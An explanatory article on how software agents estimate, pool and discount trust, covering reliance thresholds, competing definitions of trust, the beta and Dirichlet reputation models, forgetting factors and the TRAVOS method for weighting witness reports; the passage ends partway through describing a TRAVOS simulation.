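# How agents build and repair trust: direct evidence, reputation and recovery after a breach

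## What it means for one agent to trust another

Trust is one agent's estimate of whether another agent will do what the first needs. Agents have to decide whom to trust whenever they depend on each other without full knowledge, as when a bank lends to a shipowner or one program orders data from another. Economists, sociologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the word means. Some define trust as a probability, some as a set of beliefs about the other party's abilities and motives, and some as a moral relationship.

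An agent that relies on another is the trustor, and the agent it relies on is the trustee. The trustor loses what it put at stake if the trustee turns out to be a bad partner, but an agent that relies on nobody misses every gain that requires cooperation. To avoid both losses, an agent has to estimate how partners will behave, using its own dealings with them and reports from others, and revise the estimate when a partner lets it down.

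### When to rely

Take a purchasing agent, a program that buys data for a company. A supplier offers it a dataset. If the supplier delivers, the company gains 10. If the supplier fails, by sending the data late or sending rubbish, the company loses 30. Walking away is worth 0. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the supplier delivers. The expected value of hiring is then

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30,

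which is positive when p is above 30/40, or 0.75. In general, with a gain G and a loss L, the agent should rely when p > L/(G + L). At p = 0.8 it expects to gain 2, and at p = 0.7 it expects to lose 2. So a supplier that delivers seven times in ten is still a bad bet.

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman states the same rule in terms of odds. An agent should place trust if P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G. For the purchasing agent, the odds have to be better than 3 to 1. Coleman's own example is a manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned him to say that an Amsterdam yard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and the manager arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and roughly what it could gain from the shipowner's future business, but he had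 to guess the chance of repayment, which Coleman thinks is often the least certain of the three quantities.

That is why trustors look for information, and the same rule implies that information is worth most when p is near the threshold. If the purchasing agent could buy a perfect check on whether this supplier will deliver, the check would be worth 7.5 with p at 0.75, because the agent would otherwise expect to break even and could now hire only when the supplier will deliver. With p at 0.98 it would be worth 0.6, since the agent would hire anyway and would seldom regret it.

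Coleman's version of the rule assumes that the trustor neither avoids nor seeks risk. The cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, add a cap on acceptable damage. If losing 30 would bankrupt the company, the agent may reasonably refuse at any probability short of certainty. The threshold also depends on the agent's alternatives. If a second supplier offers a sure gain of 4, the first has to beat 4 instead of 0, which raises the threshold to 34/40, or 0.85.

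In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch reserved the word "trust" for cases like this one, where the possible loss is bigger than the possible gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone see no reason for the restriction. If the agent instead stands to gain 30 and lose 10, the threshold drops to 0.25, so the agent needs less trust but still needs some.

### Four terms

Trust is the estimate, p in the example. Reliance is the decision to act on it. Castelfranchi and Falcone draw the same distinction between trust, which comes in degrees, and the decision to delegate, which is yes or no. Coleman's phrase "placing trust" means reliance. Trustworthiness is the supplier's actual disposition and ability to act, whatever anybody believes. Reputation is what a population believes or records about the supplier. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) also distinguish reputation,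 a group's shared opinion, from trust, an individual's judgment.

Any two of the four can come apart.

| Pair | A case where they differ |
|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | Only one supplier sells data that the company must have by Monday. The agent puts p at 0.4 and hires it anyway. |
| Trust and trustworthiness | The supplier changed hands last night and the new owner ships invented figures. The agent's estimate is still 0.9. |
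| Trust and reputation | The market rates the supplier highly, but it botched the agent's own last three orders. |
| Reliance and trustworthiness | A newcomer would deliver every time. The agent has no evidence of this and turns it away. |
| Reliance and reputation | The agent hires a supplier with no ratings at all, because it has bought from the same people before. |
| Trustworthiness and reputation | The supplier bought its good reviews. |

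Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Errors in either direction leave the agent worse off. If it puts p at 0.9 and the true figure is 0.7, it expects to gain 6 per order but loses 2 on average. If it puts p at 0.6 and the true figure is 0.9, it turns down an average gain of 6. Castelfranchi and Falcone list subtler harms of too little trust, such as excessive checking and instructions so detailed that the trustee cannot use what it knows.

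### Is trust only a probability?

The reliance rule uses trust only as a number, and the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined it as one. *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) quotes his 1988 definition of trust as "a particular level of subjective probability" that another agent will perform a particular action. The probability is subjective because it is the trustor's own degree of belief, so two trustors with different information can hold different values. On this view, when we call someone trustworthy, we imply that the probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. The definition appeals to anyone building a purchasing agent because the agent can compute the probability from its records and compare it directly with the threshold. The beta model, for instance, turns counts of past successes and failures into an estimate.

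The economist Oliver Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, argued that if trust is a calculated risk, as definitions of this kind imply, the word is redundant. He returned to the Hambros loan. In his view, the bank lent because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of his future business. Saying that the manager "trusted" the shipowner adds nothing to this explanation and may mislead by suggesting that something other than calculation was involved. Williamson would keep the word for relations between family, friends and lovers. Cohen accepts this argument and points out that it also applies to people who trust on instinct, because a banker who lent on a hunch would still, by Gambetta's definition, hold only a favourable expectation.

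Castelfranchi and Falcone grant Williamson the conditional: if trust is nothing more than subjective probability, economists can do without it. They deny that it is nothing more. A probability of delivery has to come from somewhere, and in their account it comes from beliefs about the trustee and its situation. They write the degree of trust as a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness.

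Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how firmly the trustor believes that the supplier will have the chance to do the job, can do it, and will do it. Willingness is itself the product of two values, one for intending to do the job and one for persisting in that intention. Because the factors are multiplied, a supplier that scores 0.9 on all three ends up at 0.729, just under the purchasing agent's threshold. Multiplying also assumes that the factors are independent, so the product is too low when a capable partner creates its own opportunities, which Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves say can happen.

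They argue that a belief about ability, unlike a bare probability, gives an agent a reason to treat some news as relevant and other news as irrelevant. An agent should lower its estimate on learning that a supplier has lost all its engineers, for example, but should not change it on learning that the supplier has repainted its offices. They also argue that doubts about competence and doubts about willingness call for different precautions. They work this out most fully for a related distinction, between causes inside the trustee and causes in its surroundings. The trustor can address problems in the surroundings by setting up guarantees or better infrastructure, and problems in the trustee by working on its motives or skill.

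Two suppliers with the same chance of failure put the argument to the test. The first is honest but incompetent: willingness 1, ability 0.7. The second is skilled but dishonest: willingness 0.7, ability 1. Both have every opportunity, so p is 0.7 for each, and the reliance rule turns both away. Now give the agent two precautions, each costing 1. It can lend the supplier an engineer, which raises an ability of 0.7 to 0.95. Or it can require a deposit that the supplier forfeits to the marketplace if it fails, which raises a willingness of 0.7 to 0.95. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

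| Expected value of hiring | No precaution | Engineer | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent supplier | −2 | +7 | −3 |
| Dishonest supplier | −2 | −3 | +7 |

An agent that stores only "0.7" cannot choose between the columns, because it doesn't know why each supplier fails. With that knowledge it can make either supplier a good hire, so the reply to Williamson succeeds on this point.

It does not work in every case, though. Suppose the supplier must instead pay the buyer 20 in compensation when it fails, and this does not change its behaviour. The buyer's loss falls from 30 to 10, the threshold drops to 0.5, and both suppliers become worth hiring, with an expected gain of 4 each. Such insurance works the same way whatever causes the failure.

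A defender of Gambetta could also answer the table by giving the agent several probabilities instead of one: the chance of delivery with an engineer, with a deposit, and with neither. These would reproduce every entry without the word "trust". This seems right, so Castelfranchi and Falcone have established only that a single number is too little to act on well and that the agent needs some model of why its partners fail. Whether to call that model "trust" or "a set of conditional probabilities" matters less, and Williamson could accept the model and still object to calling it trust.

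### Ability, benevolence, integrity

Research on organisations usually divides the grounds of trust more finely. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, name three: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so a supplier that is excellent with weather data may be hopeless with medical records. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do the trustor good. Integrity is adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable.

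This model splits willingness in Castelfranchi and Falcone's scheme into benevolence and integrity, and a supplier can have one without the other. A supplier with integrity but no benevolence honours every contract but says nothing when it sees the agent order the wrong dataset. If it is benevolent but lacks integrity, it might copy a competitor's database as a favour. Ability and integrity are enough for a routine order under a complete contract, but benevolence matters in situations the contract doesn't cover. Integrity is also defined relative to the trustor, so two buyers with different principles can judge the same conduct differently. Separating these qualities also matters after a failure, because a lapse of competence and a lapse of integrity need different repairs.

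Mayer and colleagues treat these three as features of the trustee, separate from trust itself, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. They also allow for the trustor's propensity to trust, so two purchasing agents with identical records might still start from different estimates. Cohen thinks Williamson's argument defeats their definition as surely as it defeats Gambetta's, since a willingness to accept risk because one expects a good result is still a calculation.

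### Trusting and merely relying

Many philosophers would say that none of this is yet trust. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, separates trust from mere reliance. An alarm clock is reliable but not trustworthy. Kant's neighbours could rely on him to walk past the window at eight, but he did not do it for their sake and they did not think he did. Reliance can also be forced, as with the sole supplier in the table of cases. For Faulkner, a person who trusts does so willingly, and gives up precautions because they take an optimistic view of the other person's motives.

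Cohen argues that trusting a supplier, unlike betting on it, means relying on its commitment to deliver. A buyer who insists on an enforceable contract is to that extent not trusting. On this view, trust is still possible in business, because a buyer can have calculating reasons for relying on a commitment. But Cohen concedes that an observer can't tell a buyer who trusts from one who bets, because the difference lies in the buyer's psychology.

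Nickel (2017) argues for a broader notion of trust in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*. In one example, Francesca can give George $20, which he can turn into $80 and need not share. She expects some of it back because she thinks George regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. If he returns some, the two may settle into steady cooperation. If he doesn't, she may look for rules that bind him next time. Most philosophers would deny that she trusts him, but a theory meant to explain how cooperation starts has no reason to exclude her case.

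The broad notion works for programs because a purchasing agent can estimate p without deciding whether a supplier's software bears it goodwill. The narrower notion is still useful in practice. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* discusses a parent who watches the babysitter over a video link. Most people would not say that this parent trusts the babysitter. If the evening goes well, the parent has learned how the babysitter behaves on camera. Similarly, a supplier that delivers under constant inspection has given only weak evidence of what it would do without inspection.

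### Two games

Researchers study reliance with two simple games. The trust game, or investment game, comes from an experiment that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. The trustor may send some of its money to the trustee, or none. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) explains that the trustee receives triple the amount sent and can then return some of it or none. EconPort (2006), an online economics handbook, gives an example in which both players start with $10. If the trustor sends everything, it holds $0 and the trustee $40. Any return between $10 and $30 leaves neither player worse off than at the start.

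The trustee does not have to return any money. A trustee that cares only about money keeps everything, and a trustor that foresees this sends nothing, so both stay at $10 when they could have shared $40. The trustor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled sum. The purchasing agent faces a coarser version of the same game, in which it stakes everything or nothing and the supplier either delivers or does not.

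Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe had each pair play the game once, under what EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* calls a double-blind protocol. Complete anonymity meant that players had no reputation to protect, but people still sent money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports that trustors lost money on average in that first study and in many later ones. This is a problem for anyone who takes the reliance rule as a description of human behaviour. Either the senders overestimated their partners or they cared about something besides their own winnings, and the average loss alone does not show which.

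In the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at once, and each can exploit the other. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Trust does not help them. If a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 4p + 1 from defecting. The difference is p + 1, so the more a player trusts its partner, the more it gains by betraying it. The purchasing agent has a threshold only because it has nothing to gain by cheating a good supplier.

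Castelfranchi and Falcone warn against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the model of all trust. Relying on someone need not give them a reason to let you down, and it may give them a chance to show what they can do, as with a supplier that hopes for a second order. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, players can have reason to cooperate if they meet repeatedly. If two players took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 that each earns from steady cooperation.

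## Estimating trust from direct experience

The purchasing agent can estimate p in the reliance rule from its own order records. Suppose a supplier has delivered on seven orders and failed on one. The raw success rate is 7/8, or 0.875. Raw rates are unreliable when records are short, because a supplier with a single good order would score 1 and the agent would risk any sum on the second order. The beta model avoids this problem. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed it in *The Beta Reputation System* for rating traders in online markets, but it works just as well on one agent's private records.

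### The beta model

The model treats the supplier as a biased coin with a fixed but unknown chance x of delivering each order. The agent estimates x in four steps.

1. Before the first order, it regards every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is the uniform prior.
2. After r good and s bad outcomes, it multiplies the weight of each x by xʳ(1 − x)ˢ, the probability of that record if x is the true chance.
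3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. They now form a beta distribution, a curve that peaks at the raw success rate.
4. It takes the mean of the curve as its estimate:

p = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The mean is the right summary here because the value of an order, 40x − 30, rises in a straight line with x. The formula amounts to starting every supplier with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It is much older than online markets, and Wang and Singh trace it to Laplace's rule of succession in *Evidence-Based Trust*.

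Seven good outcomes and one bad one give a trust estimate of 8/10, or 0.80. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so the agent hires and expects to gain 2. A second failure lowers the estimate to 8/11, or 0.727, and the agent stops hiring.

A newcomer starts at 0.5 and needs three deliveries in a row to get past the threshold. An agent that follows the reliance rule to the letter will therefore never hire a newcomer, and so will never learn whether it should have. The supplier stuck at 0.727 has the same problem, since it gets no more orders with which to improve its record. The agent can get around this by placing small trial orders and treating the expected loss as the price of information. It can also start from a better prior. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, gives a general version of the estimate,

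p = (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2),

where a is the base rate, the agent's estimate before it has any evidence. If nine in ten suppliers in the marketplace deliver, a newcomer can start at 0.9. Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, suggest setting the base rate from the average score of the whole community.

The model is still in use. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) uses the formula as its example of a reputation model. The agents in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) are AI systems built on large language models that act and deal with others. They keep counts of this kind on one another and add other agents' reports with reduced weight.

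### How much evidence lies behind the estimate

A supplier with 7 successes and 1 failure has the same raw success rate as one with 70 and 10. Their beta estimates differ slightly, at 0.80 and 0.866, because the calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter less in a long record. The estimates differ more in their uncertainty. Under the beta distribution, there is a 30% chance that the first supplier's true rate is below 0.75, but only a 0.4% chance that the second's is. One more failure would lower the first supplier's estimate from 0.80 to 0.727, but the second's only from 0.866 to 0.855.

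Jøsang records this difference by splitting the agent's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

b = r/n, d = s/n, u = 2/n, where n = r + s + 2.

The 7–1 record gives (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), and the 70–10 record gives roughly (0.85, 0.12, 0.02). With no evidence, the triple is (0, 0, 1). The estimate is p = b + au, where the base rate a sets how much of the uncertainty u counts in the supplier's favour. The triple lets the agent distinguish a stranger from a supplier that has failed half the time, although p is 0.5 for both. The mapping can be reversed, with r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u, so an agent can store either form.

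Wang and Singh object that Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on the number of outcomes. Four successes in a row leave the agent exactly as uncertain as two successes and two failures. They define certainty from the shape of the curve instead. With no evidence, the curve f(x) is a flat line at height 1. Evidence pushes it up over some values of x and down over others, and certainty is the area between the line and the part of the curve above it:

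c = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx, taken from 0 to 1.

They prove that certainty rises with more evidence if the ratio of good to bad outcomes stays the same, and falls as the outcomes become more mixed if their number stays the same. Five good and five bad outcomes give 0.46, for example, and fifty of each give 0.70. The two measures use different scales, so only the patterns in this table are comparable:

| Record (good–bad) | Estimate p | Jøsang: 1 − u | Wang and Singh: c |
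|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 7–1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 70–10 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Under this definition, new evidence can make an agent less certain. If a supplier fails ten times and then delivers ten times, certainty rises during the failures and falls once the deliveries begin. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014) keeps this definition and uses certainty to screen out partners the agent knows too little about, even when the estimated probability of a good outcome is high.

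Wang and Singh are right that the curve is wider for a mixed record than for a clean one of the same length. But their measure gives the 4–0 and 7–1 records the same score, 0.54, the first because it is short and the second because it contains a failure. The agent should respond to a short record by placing more orders, and to a mixed one by looking for whatever sets the failures apart. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, separate missing evidence, which they call vacuity, from conflicting evidence, which they call dissonance. Keeping the two separate seems better than choosing between the original measures.

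Wang and Singh also tested their approach on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, predicting each rating from the earlier ones. Their method had the smallest average error for every seller, and Jøsang's had the largest. However, they used b as the forecast, while Jøsang uses b + au. Omitting au makes his model's forecasts too low when sellers are good, as these were, so the test is weak evidence against the beta estimate.

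When two opinions have equal probabilities, Jøsang ranks the less uncertain one higher. He cites Ellsberg's finding about an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, although nothing suggests that black is less likely. This preference is a matter of taste, and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to share it. For repeat business, the agent may even have reason to prefer the less familiar supplier, which might be much better than estimated and can be dropped if it turns out to be worse. For example, records of 7–1 and 79–19 both give exactly 0.80. If the agent could find out each supplier's true rate and drop any supplier whose rate was below 0.75, it would expect 3.2 per order from the first and only 2.1 from the second.

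### Forgetting old evidence

A long record can hide a recent change. A supplier with 100 deliveries behind it would have to fail 33 times in a row before the plain beta estimate fell below 0.75. To avoid this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, each time a new outcome arrives:

r ← λr + 1 after a success, and r ← λr after a failure,

with s updated in the opposite way. At λ = 0.9, an outcome from ten orders ago counts for about a third of a new one.

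Forgetting also puts a ceiling on trust. In an unbroken good record, the weights are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 10. The estimate therefore cannot exceed (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12, or about 0.917, however long the supplier keeps delivering. In general, the ceiling is (2 − λ)/(3 − 2λ).

| Forgetting factor | Most the record can weigh | Ceiling on p | Failures in a row before the agent stops hiring |
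|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.750 | It never starts |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.813 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.990 | 28 |

The last column assumes a long perfect record before the first failure. An agent with λ = 0.5 can never hire anyone at a threshold of 0.75. An agent with λ = 0.9 can hire at the present stakes, where the loss from a failure is 30, but if that loss were more than 110, the threshold would be above 11/12 and even a flawless supplier would never qualify. So λ has to suit the stakes as well as the supplier.

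The same limits appear in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which applies the model to language-model agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly. The language model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes trust from the counts. The result always stays between 1/12 and 11/12. Trust can't fall below 1/12 because forgetting limits the weight of bad evidence too, which also lets a supplier regain trust after a failure.

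### When forgetting helps

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out when forgetting improves the estimate. They model the trustee as a machine that moves at random between several states, each with its own probability of success. The observer sees the outcomes but not the states. For any such machine that can keep returning to all its states and has no fixed cycle, they derive an exact formula for the long-run error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true probability of success on the next occasion.

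The paper proves that if the trustee never changes state, the error shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1. Forgetting can only make the estimate worse in that case, because it discards evidence that is still good. The paper also proves that if the trustee does change, the expected estimate approaches the trustee's long-run average success rate as λ approaches 1.

That average can be useless for deciding when to hire. In their example, the trustee spends equal time in each of four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the trustee were a supplier, the purchasing agent would settle on an estimate of 0.5 and never hire it, even though it delivers without fail a quarter of the time. If those good periods are long, an agent that forgets older evidence can notice one and hire the supplier while it lasts.

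If the spells are short, forgetting again makes the estimate worse. ElSalamouny and colleagues plotted the error for this example at different levels of stability (the probability that the trustee stays in its current state). Below a stability of 0.5, the error was lowest with λ close to 1, because a good spell is probably over by the time the agent notices it, so the average is a better guide than the last few outcomes. Forgetting helped only when the trustee rarely changed state, and with very stable trustees the error was highly sensitive to the exact value of λ. These results come from plots of a single example, so the threshold of 0.5 may not apply to other trustees.

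An agent therefore needs to know how often its suppliers change their behaviour before it can choose λ, but it usually doesn't know this. One rule of thumb, which ElSalamouny and colleagues quote from earlier work, sets λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of outcomes over which behaviour stays constant. At m = 10 this gives 0.9, but the rule doesn't include a way to estimate m. Wang, Hang and Singh let the agent adjust the factor itself. The agent treats its own past record as an adviser making predictions about the supplier, and gives the past more weight when new outcomes match the record and less when they don't. In their simulations this produced accurate estimates for trustees that often changed their behaviour, without anyone having to tune the factor by hand.

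### Where the assumptions fail

The plain beta model assumes independent outcomes, a stable trustee and comparable tasks, but real suppliers can violate all three assumptions.

The first assumption is that outcomes are independent. Suppose a supplier has delivered twelve times without a failure, which puts p at 0.93. The agent then places five orders on the same afternoon, the supplier's server crashes, and all five fail. Counting five failures lowers p to 13/19, or 0.68, and the agent drops the supplier. Counting the crash as one failure gives 13/15, or 0.87, and the agent keeps ordering. The right count depends on why the orders failed, which the formula doesn't take into account.

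A trustee's behavior can vary in more than one way, and forgetting old evidence helps with only some of them. Wang, Hang and Singh mention a restaurant that has experienced waiters at dinner and novices at lunch. A customer who keeps a single record for both meals will overrate lunch and underrate dinner, and no forgetting factor will fix that, because the service depends on the time of day. They also simulate a scam artist who behaves well for the first half of the run and badly afterwards. Forgetting speeds up the reaction to this change but cannot predict it. Their model, like the beta model, assumes that trustees do not respond to rewards and penalties, which excludes a supplier that behaves well only while it is building a reputation.

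Tasks may also differ in size or kind. A supplier that has filled twenty orders worth $5 each has shown little about how it would handle one worth $50,000. Jøsang and Ismail allow the agent to weight each outcome by the value of the transaction, so that many trivial successes cannot outweigh one expensive failure. This weighting helps with differences in size, but the agent needs to keep separate records for different kinds of task.

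### Graded outcomes

So far every order has been either a success or a failure, but a dataset can arrive complete, late or corrupted. Jøsang and Ismail split such an outcome between the two counts, so a half-satisfactory order adds 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s. But the counts then can't distinguish ten half-satisfactory orders from five complete successes and five complete failures.

Jøsang and Haller keep a separate count for each grade. They replace the beta distribution with its generalisation to more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution. With k grades and Rᵢ past outcomes at grade i, the estimated probability of that grade next time is

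(Rᵢ + 2aᵢ)/(R₁ + … + Rₖ + 2),

where the base rate aᵢ is 1/k unless the agent knows better. With k = 2 this is the beta estimate again. On a five-grade scale, five ratings at the bottom and five at the top give each extreme a probability of 0.45. Ten average ratings give the middle grade 0.87. Averaged into one score, both suppliers come out at exactly 0.5.

The extra detail can change the purchasing agent's decision. Suppose that of eight orders, six arrived on time, one was late and one was rubbish. If the agent treats the late order as a failure, p is 7/10 and it expects to lose 2 on the next order. Now suppose that a late dataset in fact costs the company only 5. The Dirichlet estimates are 0.667 for on time and 0.167 each for late and rubbish, so the expected value is

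0.667 × 10 − 0.167 × 5 − 0.167 × 30 = 0.83,

and the supplier is worth hiring. Certainty extends to graded outcomes too, as Wang works out in the dissertation *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems*.

### Trust that differs by task

Ability is specific to a domain, so a supplier's record with one kind of data may reveal little about its ability with another. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) likewise describes the reliability of language-model agents as "highly context-dependent". An agent can keep separate counts for each task, but it will then have very little evidence about most of them.

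Suppose a supplier has delivered 18 of 20 weather orders and one of two medical orders. Pooling all 22 orders gives an estimate of 0.83 for the next medical order, and the agent hires the supplier. Using only the medical orders gives 0.5, and it doesn't. A compromise is to use the weather estimate, 0.864, as the base rate for medical orders, which gives (1 + 2 × 0.864)/4, or 0.68, still too low to hire. The 2 that multiplies the base rate is a chosen weight, and Jøsang and Haller allow larger values when the agent has good prior information. A weight of 10 gives (1 + 10 × 0.864)/12, or 0.80, and the agent hires the supplier.

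The decision therefore depends on how similar the two tasks are, which the agent can't tell from the supplier's short record alone. The agent could look at other suppliers that sell both kinds of data. If suppliers that are good at one are usually good at the other, the agent has reason to use a larger number.

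## Using other agents' reports

An agent has no records of a supplier it has never hired. It could place trial orders, but with p at 0.5 the first one has an expected cost of 10. Other buyers may already know how the supplier behaves. The simplest way to use their reports is to add their counts to the agent's own, as Jøsang and Ismail do. If the agent has seen one delivery and two other buyers report records of 4–0 and 5–1, the pooled record is 10–1 and the estimate is 11/13, or 0.85.

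*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) sets out when other agents' reports are as good as direct experience. The supplier must treat all its customers alike, the witnesses must tell the truth, and everyone must mean the same thing by success. Any of these conditions can fail. A supplier may keep its best staff for its biggest customer. A competitor may report unfairly bad results, or a business partner unfairly good ones. An honest witness may count a late dataset as a success when the agent using the report would not.

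Pooled ratings can be meaningless when raters use different standards. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback on them. The feedback ranges from scores out of 100 to response times in milliseconds and revenue in dollars, and ERC-8004 doesn't fix the units. Its summary function returns a plain mean, so four scores of 90 and one response time of 2,000 milliseconds would average 472.

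Collecting reports also takes time, so an agent with plenty of direct evidence may do better without them. Teacy and colleagues have the agent ask others for reports only when its confidence is below a set minimum. Confidence here is the probability that the supplier's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the agent's estimate. With a margin of 0.1, 7 successes and 1 failure give a confidence of 0.58, while 70 successes and 10 failures give about 0.99. An agent that requires 0.95 would ask for reports in the first case but not in the second.

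### Discounting a report

Discounting means that the less an agent trusts a source, the less weight it gives that source's report. Suppose a witness has given the purchasing agent eight reports, all of which proved right. The witness now reports that a new supplier has delivered seven times and failed once. Jøsang and Ismail discount such a report using the triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

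1. The agent's belief in the witness is w = 8/(8 + 0 + 2) = 0.8.
2. The report of 7–1 corresponds to the triple (0.7, 0.1, 0.2).
3. The agent multiplies the belief and the disbelief by w, which gives 0.56 and 0.08. Everything left over, 0.36, becomes uncertainty.
4. It turns the new triple back into counts: 2 × 0.56/0.36 = 3.11 good outcomes and 2 × 0.08/0.36 = 0.44 bad ones.

The estimate is (3.11 + 1)/(3.11 + 0.44 + 2) = 0.74, just short of the threshold of 0.75. Had the agent seen the same eight outcomes itself, it would have been at 0.80 and would have hired. In one formula, a report of r good and s bad outcomes counts as

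r′ = 2wr/((1 − w)(r + s) + 2) good outcomes,

and the bad ones follow in the same way, with s in place of the r in the numerator.

A witness's report counts for at most 2w/(1 − w) outcomes, however long a record the witness claims. At w = 0.8, the limit is 8 outcomes. A witness that claims 7,000 deliveries and 1,000 failures can therefore raise the supplier's score only to 0.80, so it gains little by inflating its numbers.

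The less an agent trusts a witness, the more uncertain the witness's report leaves it about the supplier. If all eight earlier reports had been wrong, w would be 0 and the agent would ignore the new one. This wastes some information, since an agent that knows a witness always reports the opposite of the truth can learn as much from it as from an honest witness. But if the agent reverses a known liar's reports, the liar can easily fool it by starting to tell the truth. Under this rule, w is also 0 for a complete stranger, so the agent ignores its report too.

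### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second witness, with the same 8–0 record, also reports 7–1. If the second witness has dealt with the supplier itself, the agent can add both discounted reports. The total is 6.22 good and 0.89 bad outcomes, which gives an estimate of 0.79 and a good reason to hire. If the second witness has never met the supplier and is repeating the first one's report, both reports describe the same eight orders, and the estimate should stay at 0.74. An agent that can't tell these cases apart counts those orders twice and hires a supplier it should have turned away, even though nobody lied.

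Discounting does not prevent this error. Suppose the second witness says that its report is hearsay from the first. The agent then discounts the report once for each link, with a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the report counts as 1.84 good and 0.26 bad outcomes. Alone, it would give an estimate of 0.69, but added to the original report it gives 0.78, which is still over the threshold. Jøsang and Ismail therefore require that no report be counted more than once.

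The agent can meet this requirement by asking witnesses only for what they saw themselves. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes a system by Yu and Singh in which an agent that can't answer a question sends back a referral, the name of another agent that probably can. The asker follows the referrals until it reaches someone with first-hand experience. First-hand reports can still overlap. If the supplier's server crashed once and five buyers each lost an order, the agent will receive five reports of one event.

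### Learning which witnesses are accurate

The discounting example assumed the agent already had a record for the witness. TRAVOS is a method for building one. Each time a witness gives an opinion of a supplier and the agent then deals with that supplier, the agent stores the opinion with the outcome. When the witness gives a new opinion, the agent looks up what happened after similar ones. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins and treats opinions in the same bin as similar.

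Suppose a witness reports nine deliveries and one failure. The beta estimate from that record is 0.83, which falls in the top bin, from 0.8 to 1. The agent counts the successes and failures that followed the witness's earlier opinions in that bin and forms a beta distribution from them. The share of this distribution that lies inside the bin is ρ, the probability that the witness is accurate. The agent then moves the mean and standard deviation of the reported distribution towards those of the flat distribution, which represents total ignorance, until a fraction ρ of the original distance remains. Finally, it converts the result back into counts.

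| Deliveries after earlier top-bin opinions | ρ | The 9–1 report counts as | Estimate from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.20 | 0.6–0.2 | 0.57 |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.91 | 7.1–1.0 | 0.80 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.68 | 3.7–0.8 | 0.73 |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.01 | 0.0–0.0 | 0.50 |

Unlike Jøsang and Ismail's rule, this gives a stranger's report a little weight. It is still cautious, because in the third row the witness reported 0.83 and nine orders in ten succeeded, yet its report alone isn't enough to justify hiring. Wider bins would make the agent more lenient since, as Teacy and colleagues point out, the number of bins in effect sets how much error the agent accepts.

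The method works without identifying why a report was wrong. It gives less weight to any witness whose opinions fail to predict what the agent will experience, whether that witness lies, has lax standards or honestly reports unusually good treatment from the supplier.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 suppliers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A buyer with no experience of its own estimated each supplier's rate from the reports of 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true records, noisy ones added random error, and liars inverted their estimates, reporting 0.9 as 0.1. The researchers compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta system that filters out reports far from the average.

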